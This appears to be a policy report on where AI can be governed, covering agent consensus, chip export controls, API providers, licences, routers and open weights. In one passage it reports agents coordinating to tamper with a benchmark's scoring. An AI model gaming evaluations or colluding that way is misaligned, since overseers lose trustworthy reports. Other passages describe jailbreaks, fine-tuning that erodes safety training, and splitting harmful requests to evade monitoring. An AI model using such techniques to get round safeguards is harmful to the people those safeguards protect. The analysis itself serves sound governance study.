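A committed agent with the wrong answer would violate the second assumption, because it never changes its answer. A few wrong agents at large hubs could violate the third. The theorem therefore does not cover the kind of minority that did best in Passaro and colleagues' simulations.

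The proof uses the average behaviour of models with the same number of neighbours, which is a good approximation for large networks over a limited time. The controller adjusts a setting for the whole network, such as the prompt's instructions or the amount of computing each model may use. The theorem can help an operator judge such a setting, but it doesn't identify which agents to control.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) considers a different arrangement, in which a language model supervises conventional controllers. For example, the model might choose the speed that a group of vehicles should keep while ordinary software operates their engines and brakes. If that software stays stable when its inputs are slightly wrong, and the language model rarely makes large errors, the vehicles should stay close to the desired speed. Their deviation from it would depend on the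 size of the model's errors and the time between its decisions. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem" and identify the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

If the shared model is the node to control, it matters whether anyone can steer that model. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to answer this question by treating a model's internal representations as states and applying ideas such as controllability to them.

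### From simulated populations to deployed agents

Deployed agents often disagree about more than which letter to use. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, asked 36 agents to agree on red or blue. If they all agreed, each agent earned £0.20 for its preferred colour or £0.15 for the other. Otherwise, they earned nothing. Six open-weight models reached agreement in 7.6 per cent of games. ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 71 per cent, partly because its agents gave up their preferred colour more readily when most of their neighbours chose the other. But even its agents never reached agreement when they were in tightly knit clusters and couldn't send messages.

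Results from older models may therefore be a poor guide to newer ones, and agents working for different clients may not form a shared convention. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) likewise found that opinions could stay divided when agents mostly had neighbours like themselves, and that the pattern varied with the model.

The effect of population size is also uncertain. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents could agree on an arbitrary choice only below a critical group size, which varied by model. Most of Flint and colleagues' simulated populations had no such limit. Their agents learned from one partner at a time and earned points for matching, so the rules of interaction may matter as much as the number of agents.

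Large populations of agents already exist. Passaro and colleagues point to Moltbook, a social network where hundreds of thousands of AI agents interact in a very hierarchical structure. They also describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while working together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale outside a laboratory game, but it doesn't show whether a few of them led the rest.

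Because Moltbook is hierarchical, the results for uneven networks are the most relevant. The median share in those networks, 2.6 per cent, is 260 of the 10,000 simulated agents, and would be 5,200 in a population of 200,000. A single customer could run even that many agents, so finding out who could steer such a population would also require knowing who operates each agent.

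## Is computing hardware the place to intervene?

AI agents run on chips no matter who operates them, so many people who want to govern AI have proposed intervening near the top of the chip supply chain. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power, or compute, is easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models.

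Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on four properties. Large-scale training is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a supplier can refuse to provide them, whereas anyone who has a copy of an algorithm can make another. Compute is quantifiable, so lawmakers can set a limit and inspectors can check it. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps of chip production. Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues also warn that badly designed controls could harm privacy and the economy and concentrate power.

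In late 2026 the concentration of chip production is the most secure of the four, with ASML still the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Compute is also easy to quantify, at least in principle. American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

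The other two properties have limits. A data centre that draws a hundred megawatts is hard to hide, but its power use doesn't show who is renting the machines, and a crate of chips is easy to hide. Suppliers can exclude buyers only from chips they haven't yet sold. Once a chip is in a foreign data centre, its maker usually can't turn it off, so export controls reduce the supply of new chips but leave existing ones in use.

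### From one node to many

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China since October 2022. The controls have grown "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the department also relaxed its policy on China.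 The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review of licence applications.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again. It covers four kinds of case:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the capacity of about 760 H100s.
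- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass chips on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- Foundries and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted one, and they have fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer lacks US approval.
- Most of the 2025 framework is formally gone, including its control on closed models' weights.

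In the twelve-firm example, a regulator could stop the whole flow at the foundry or the chip designer, but real chips have other paths. A buyer can resell them to a firm in China, a data centre can rent them out, and a Chinese designer can order its own chips from a foreign foundry. Each part of the November rule is meant to close one of these paths, so the controls now apply to distributors, foundries and data centres on several continents.

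The United States also lacks sole authority over the firms furthest upstream, since ASML is Dutch and Japanese firms make other essential tools. BIS's report for 2025 put chip-making equipment at the centre of its work with allies, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *Weekly Bulletin on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026). By August 2026 Japan had tightened its own controls on such equipment, according to another issue of the bulletin.

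### How many chips got through?

Data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI's summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips, though the number could be lower because newer chips draw more power. Some may have arrived legally, before a restriction applied or under a licence.

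Prosecutions reveal some of the illegal trade. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *Several US cybersecurity companies support a bill to prevent AI chip smuggling* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik that cites NBC. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips. In November, House Democrats asked for records of an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore case involving Nvidia chips, to find out whether officials had mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

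The controls may still be useful despite leakage on this scale. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support, and a company can't plan a huge data centre around deliveries that might stop. Nobody can observe how many chips Chinese firms would have bought without the controls, so any estimate of how much computing capacity the controls have denied China depends on a guess.

The performance of Chinese models is indirect evidence of how well American controls work. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that the controls had so far helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese rivals were finding workarounds. It also reports that Chinese models have gained users abroad through low prices and improving capabilities. Longpre and colleagues found that open models from Chinese developers were downloaded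 slightly more than American ones in the year to August 2025.

Comparing American and Chinese models can't isolate the effect of the controls. Advocates of the controls can point to the remaining American lead, and critics to the strength of the Chinese models. But American firms also had a head start and more money, and Chinese firms might have done even better with unlimited chips.

The November rule at least had a quick commercial effect. By 5 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That shows how far the effects of an input at the chip layer can spread, but a delayed contract may still go ahead with a licence, and a Chinese customer that loses one supplier may find another.

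### Can a chip prove where it is?

If officials could check where chips are, resale would be harder to hide. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to detect whether they have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In November, lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip security bills to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It had not become law as of early December.

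The draft allows several methods, including inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips. The last method usually relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but a chip can seem closer only if someone extracts its key.

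The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip makers, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm this. The companies urging Congress to pass the bill also have a commercial interest. Three of them, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, acknowledged in a letter that they develop location technology and would benefit. They argued that chip makers would also benefit, because better checks would speed up export approvals.

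The Act's details could matter more than the technology. The Commerce Department would choose among the methods and could settle for periodic inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that a data centre could move smuggled chips elsewhere before a scheduled visit, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this by giving little or no notice. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects to the deadline, which would give the department a year from enactment to impose the requirement. Chips already abroad would be harder to cover, since some may not be able to sign such a message securely.

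### Who is using it?

A chip can be where its export licence requires while a company in another country uses it over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that, until November, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad. To close that gap, someone has to know who the data centre's customers are.

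The Commerce Department had proposed a general solution in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud firms to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of those customers trained a very capable model. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

The November 2026 rule is narrower but is in force. Whether it applies depends on what a supplier knows about who will use the data centre and where those users' parent companies are based. Morrison Foerster advises data centres and cloud firms to reassess their customer checks promptly. Those already providing Chinese companies with computing above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

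The United States can't disconnect a Malaysian data centre's existing machines, so it threatens to withhold future chips. That threat should work well on a large cloud firm that intends to keep buying from Nvidia. It would probably have less effect on a shell company set up to fill one building with chips and rent them out until they are obsolete. Such a company might also defeat the rule, which depends on honest information, by concealing who its customers are.

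### Slowing AI down without steering it

Suppose a laboratory has 100 racks of chips and uses 90 to develop medical models and 10 to develop hacking tools. If a government halves the laboratory's supply to stop the hacking work, the laboratory can keep all 10 racks on hacking tools and cut the medical work to 40. To be sure of reducing the hacking work at all, the government has to take away more than 90 racks, which could end the medical work.

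Controlling chips limits the total amount of computing, but the owner decides how to divide it among uses. The same chips can be used to train a translation model or design a weapon, and an official can't tell which the owner has chosen by counting them. The foundry is also five steps from the applications in the twelve-firm example, and long chains like this are slow to steer and take a lot of effort.

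The November rule sorts customers mainly by where their parent company is based, so a hospital group and a missile maker both headquartered in Beijing would face the same threshold. Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products to show people. This exception depends on how the hardware is used, so a data centre has to learn something about what its customers run in order to apply it.

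A ceiling on computing is enough for some aims. A government doesn't have to know what each model is for if it wants to delay all very large training runs, or to keep a hostile state from having as much computing as domestic companies. It could also steer developers by attaching conditions to a licence, such as requiring the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities, and refusing chips to those who don't comply. But somebody would still have to check the tests, because control over the hardware only lets the government penalize buyers.

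### Making do with fewer chips

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing. Suppose training a certain kind of model takes eight times as much computing as a country has, and researchers halve the requirement every year. After three years, the country will be able to train the model without getting any new chips.

How much improvements in algorithms matter depends on the purpose of the limit on computing power. A limit meant to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's reach has to fall as algorithms improve, and eventually it will apply to ordinary computers. The limit lasts longer if it is meant to preserve a lead, because the country with more chips can use the better algorithms too.

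Scarcity may encourage efficiency. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the first American limits. BIS banned exports of the H800 to China in 2023. DeepSeek's cluster was still nearly three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so the rule would apply to a similar cluster in a foreign data centre.

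Running a finished model is much harder to limit than training one. The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange results, so they usually need to be close together with fast connections, but separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up about 671 gigabytes and fit in the memory of one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. The November threshold would allow a customer to rent more than ninety such servers in one data centre, since an H200 has the same TPP as an H100. The rule counts linked data centres as one, but a company could rent from several unrelated ones. Smaller and compressed models can run on office computers, where chip controls are unlikely to reach them.

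China can also make its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the American controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese competitors. Huang has an interest in making this argument because Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese company that can't count on getting Nvidia's chips has more reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's, and each company that does so makes the next American restriction less effective. The controls on chip-making tools are meant to prevent this by keeping Chinese chips slower and scarcer. The less well they work, the more the controls on finished chips help Chinese chip makers by shielding them from American competition.

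### China's controls on other nodes

China has less authority over the chip supply chain, but it has authority over some widely used models. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would restrict exports of methods for designing AI chips with stacked parts, so Beijing is also trying to protect some of its own hardware knowledge.

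The Chinese draft treats remote access the opposite way from the American rule. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, even if the models contained restricted technology. The controls would apply when a company deployed such a model on servers overseas. This makes sense for a government that wants to keep control of the technology, because a company can end an online service but may be unable to recover the weights from a foreign server. The exemption might not last for the strongest models. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to those models.

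The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. A spokesperson said they did not target any country. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the *Global Times* the controls would stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. They could also give Beijing something to trade for looser American controls.

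Public comment closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register certain technology transfers since the day of the announcement. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to an account affiliated with Chinese state television cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration could let officials learn of a release, and perhaps stop it, before the weights leave the company. The draft excludes technology already public, so it would not apply to the Chinese models that people around the world have already downloaded.

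## Can model providers, APIs and orchestration layers steer what is built on them?

Companies that run models behind an API have finer control than chip makers because every request passes through their systems. This gives them a much better chance of telling whether a laboratory is using AI for medicine or for hacking, which an official can't tell by counting chips. But their control extends only to the customers they keep, and some customers can switch to another company's model by changing one line of code.

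### What a provider can do through an API

A provider can train its model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, set terms of use and cut customers off. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for a very wide range of requests. Anthropic expects someone eventually will, so it also monitors how people use the model, and it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for this purpose.

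A provider can also treat some requests differently from others. When Fable 5 returned from suspension in July 2026, Anthropic automatically passed some coding and debugging work to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to the blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026). A provider has to know who its users are to treat them differently. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

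These controls can take effect within hours, as in the shutdown of June 2026. But they don't affect anyone who uses another company's model, and a careful attacker can evade them by splitting a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

### What survives once the weights are public

A provider that publishes a model's weights can no longer filter or monitor people's use of the model, or cut off their access. It still decides how to train the model and what licence to attach, so its remaining influence depends on whether the effects of that training and the licence terms persist when other developers modify the model.

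Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied this using a network whose nodes are models and datasets. An upstream choice binds a downstream developer if nothing the developer does to its own part of the chain can reverse it. To find out when this happens, they described the original, or base, model as a weighted sum of features it has learned to detect:

f_p(x) = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(x)

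The downstream developer keeps the features φᵢ but replaces the weights wᵢ with new ones, rᵢ. Suppose the base model scores job applicants, and its developer has trained it so that an applicant's sex hardly affects the score. Let ε_p be the largest effect that remains, and let ε_v be the largest effect in the downstream model. The downstream developer has a different aim, which is to keep the effect of age below η_v. Hopkins and colleagues proved that

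(ε_v / ε_p) C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v C₆

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights, and C₅ and C₆ depend on the details of the models.

Nothing here forces ε_v to be small, so the downstream developer can undo the original constraint. But this takes larger weights, which the right-hand side allows only if η_v rises too. If C₅ and C₆ stay the same, letting sex matter ten times as much raises the lowest achievable η_v tenfold. The base model's developer can therefore make an outcome harder to achieve downstream, but can't rule it out.

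The team also trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds regardless of whether the background was land or water. The more strongly they constrained the base model to be fair, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness became in the models fine-tuned from it. The type of fairness they imposed on the base model also affected this trade-off more than the type they chose downstream. A well-meant constraint on a base model can therefore hinder a downstream developer with similar goals.

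The theorem applies only if the downstream developer does not change the features, and in the experiments the team retrained only the final layer. Developers of language models often adjust earlier layers too, which changes the features, so the theorem's bound no longer holds.

Fine-tuning often weakens a language model's safety training. In *NeST* (2026), attempts to get forbidden answers succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time on the original models and 53.8 per cent of the time on ten models fine-tuned from them. Developers may not intend this. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that one round of harmless training, on subjects such as maths or medicine, could change a model's refusal score by as much as 64.5 percentage points, though the effect varied greatly with the model and the subject. Other developers remove refusals on purpose. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) included some of the resulting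 models in its tests, which drew on about 2,700 derivatives of four small open-weight models.

*NeST* presents a method for repairing the damage. It identifies the groups of neurons most important for safety in the base model and briefly retrains the same neurons in a derived model. This cut the success rate of attacks to 0.8 per cent. A provider could publish such a repair for every model derived from its own, but each developer would have to choose to apply it.

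### How licence terms get lost

Licences are the provider's other remaining tool, but Laufer and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of them change between a model and those derived from it. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires developers to pass its terms on with any derived model and prohibits uses such as sexual chatbots. Yet when the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions.

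If each new generation had a 15 per cent chance of changing its licence, only about 44 per cent of models would still have the original one after five generations. Restrictive licences probably disappear faster, since the 15 per cent average includes many models with permissive licences that developers had little reason to change. A provider keeps its legal rights when a developer drops its terms, but people using later models may never learn that the terms exist.

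Explanations also get less reliable along a supply chain. Hopkins and colleagues considered a company that builds a hiring tool on other companies' models and must explain each decision by combining its suppliers' explanations with its own. They proved that the error in these explanations can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. If each link doubled it, an error at the start of a six-model chain would be 32 times as large by the end. In simulations, rejected applicants had to change more about themselves if they followed the combined explanation than if they followed an explanation of the whole system. A regulator that questions only the last firm in the chain may therefore get a poor explanation of the product's behavior.

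### A head start of a few weeks

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to control a dangerous ability by limiting access to the model that had it. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Cloud companies helped enforce the limit. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that Amazon's cloud service offered the model only to organisations on an approved list.

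The restriction on Claude Mythos worked for that model, but it couldn't stop other companies from reaching the same level. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it had a similar ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already on general sale. The institute thinks such abilities are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, so any company that builds a better general model may produce them without trying.

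Anthropic had warned at the launch that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It also reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Once users install the fix for a flaw, attackers can't exploit that flaw, whatever model they have. A short delay can therefore have a lasting benefit, depending on how many flaws the partners fixed before similar models spread.

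### When the customer objects to the terms

Terms of use can also fail when a customer is powerful enough to refuse them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to accept this in February.

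On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The restrictions also cover contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work.

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court would probably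 agree to rehear it, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A provider's influence over its models may therefore drive customers away, even though it makes the provider attractive to regulators. The dispute also shows the limits of steering by contract, since Anthropic's terms could keep Claude out of uses the company objected to but couldn't stop the Pentagon from pursuing those uses with another model.

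### What users did when Fable 5 disappeared

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was something close to an experiment, because it cut off every user at once. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers on GitHub who had used the model during its first three days. Programmers on GitHub propose changes to shared code in pull requests, and Anthropic's coding agent can add a line to each one naming the model that helped write it.

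While Fable 5 was available, 82.3 per cent of these developers' pull requests named it. During the suspension, that share fell to 0.9 per cent, and 74.6 per cent named Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, only 26.9 per cent named it. The figures cover only work done with Anthropic's models, so they don't show how many developers moved some of their work to another company's models.

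Losing the model seems to have made little difference to how much these developers finished. The share of pull requests accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, after allowing for changes among developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout, but this difference could easily be chance. Each developer opened about five pull requests a day before and during the suspension. Code quality could have fallen without affecting these figures, because more than 90 per cent of requests were accepted anyway and, in a sample, 95 per cent were merged by the people who wrote them. The model was also only three days old, so nobody had had time to come to depend on it.

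Some users may have left Anthropic altogether. *Quantitative Analysis* used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer. Anthropic's share of traffic there fell from 20.7 per cent in the week Fable 5 came out to 17.6 per cent at the end of June. The share of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, reportedly rose from zero to 6.7 per cent, though the post's daily figures imply that it started at 1 or 2 per cent. Z.ai released a much stronger version, GLM-5.2, four days after the suspension began, so some customers would probably have switched to it anyway.

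The US government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a time, according to Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way*. It had no similar control over Z.ai, whose model weights anyone could download. The order may also have failed to keep the ability it targeted from foreign users. Anthropic said the method behind the order had found only flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government had not given the company any details of a more serious concern.

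### How easily do customers switch?

If model provider L1 in the twelve-firm example added a filter its customers disliked, router R could send all its requests to L2 instead. Application A5, which buys only from L1, would have to accept the filter until it found another supplier. How much a provider can steer its customers therefore depends on how many of them buy only from it.

Few applications on OpenRouter are tied to one model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales there from 2024 to 2026. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 per cent within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The losses came from applications switching models rather than shutting down. The market was growing so quickly that the typical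 model still on sale after a year earned almost as much as before, but it influenced a far smaller part of the market.

The speed varied with the task and the customer:

| Customers | Reason for switching | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users on GitHub | Loss of access | About a day |
| Programming applications on OpenRouter | Newer models | 9 weeks for a model to lose half its share |
| Role-play applications on OpenRouter | Newer models | 7 months for a model to lose half its share |
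| Translation applications on OpenRouter | Newer models | No decline |
| The Pentagon | Its own order to remove Claude | Up to 180 days allowed |

OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be able to switch models. Large companies that negotiate their own contracts don't appear in the data, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to switch more slowly because they have tested and integrated a particular model. Ordinary users seem to be flexible too. In a survey of 170 active users of AI chat assistants, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82.4 per cent used at least two, though respondents knew more about technology than most people.

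Open-weight models have made it easier to leave a model provider. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, but by July 2026 closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled 23 per cent, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The second figure leaves out other companies' closed models, so the total share of closed models fell by less than the difference between the two figures. DeepSeek had the largest share in the last week of June, at 22.1 per cent, so a filter adopted by any one developer would have affected less than a quarter of the traffic, even if no users had switched models to avoid it.

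Moving a long conversation to a new provider briefly raises the price, because providers store text they have already processed and charge less to reuse it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that sending a conversation of 200,000 tokens (word fragments) to a new provider cost about 26 times as much as continuing with the old one. The higher price applied only to the first request, because the new provider then stored the text too.

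Other ties last longer, such as the years of history a chat service may hold for a user, or the tools a company may have built around one model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) presents an economic model of a provider that competes with its own customers. It suggests that such a provider has the most power where customers depend heavily on its particular AI model, and less where they can easily send requests elsewhere.

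### Routers

Companies increasingly use routers to spread their requests among providers. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. A router's operator can drop a model, make a safer one the default or apply the same filter to models from many companies. The operator can also act as quickly as a provider. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5, the cloud company Vercel suspended the model for everyone on its router, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

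A router's influence depends on who picks the model. If customers name the model they want, the operator only passes on the request, and customers who dislike its rules can go straight to the provider or run their own routing software. If customers leave the choice to the router, its operator can move them all at once, perhaps without their noticing. On 16 and 17 June, just as GLM-5.2 came out, traffic to the old GLM-5.1 model on OpenRouter jumped to about four or five times its usual level, then collapsed two days later. *Quantitative Analysis* could not establish whether software or people had made the switch.

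Customers using an open-weight model can switch to another company that hosts it and keep the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) estimates that sending about 1.5 million requests to various hosts of one Qwen model cost 37.8 per cent less than the official price. Hosts may differ in quality, but customers who already use several could easily avoid one that introduced a filter.

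### Agent protocols

Agents also need a way to connect to tools and data, and many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024. In December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. No single model provider therefore owns the standard.

Protocol maintainers can make good practice easier, for instance by agreeing on how agents should identify themselves, but they can't make developers follow it. MCP's rules require applications to get a user's consent before an agent uses a tool, but the protocol can't enforce this, so a developer can ignore the rule or connect the agent to the tool another way.

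A shared protocol such as MCP also weakens providers' hold on their customers, because a tool built for one company's model can work with another's. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that applications that use MCP often still tie users to one provider through their login systems, choice of models and stored memories.

### Model hubs

Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, is in a good position to slow the loss of licence terms. It already records the parent and the licence of many models, so it could warn developers when a model's licence conflicts with its parent's, or copy the parent's terms onto the new model's page. It could also show whether anyone had tested a derived model's safety since it was last fine-tuned. These measures would miss models whose developers don't disclose the parent, and developers who found the measures a nuisance could publish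 elsewhere.

Taking a model down would achieve less, because anyone with a copy could upload it to another site the same day.

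## Where should governance aim when firms can adapt?

The calculations so far do not allow for developers moving a banned model to another website. In the equation dx/dt = Ax + Bu, the controller's inputs, u, change the nodes' states, x, but not the network, A. That is reasonable for inert goods such as stored flour, but a company can read a draft rule a year before it takes effect, lobby against it, move the affected work abroad, or drop the supplier through which the rule would have reached it. The regulator's input then changes A as well as x, and targets computed from the old network may be wrong for the new one.

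### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Companies can undo a rule's effect even while obeying it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how in a game between a generalist, which makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts the model for a particular use. (Laufer and Kleinberg also worked on the study of model family trees.) The moves come in a fixed order:

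1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and brings its safety to β₀.
4. The specialist adapts the model and brings its safety to β₁, the level that customers get.

Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and safety is its only feature. If the generalist's share of the revenue is δ, the two profits are

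U_G = δβ₁ − β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squares make each extra bit of safety cost more than the last. With an equal split and no rule, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than the product's current level. This makes the product less safe, because the generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever model it receives. The generalist therefore adds no safety and saves the cost, while the specialist does all the safety work and stops at 0.49. The table uses the game's formulas with an equal split.

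| Minimum safety | Generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

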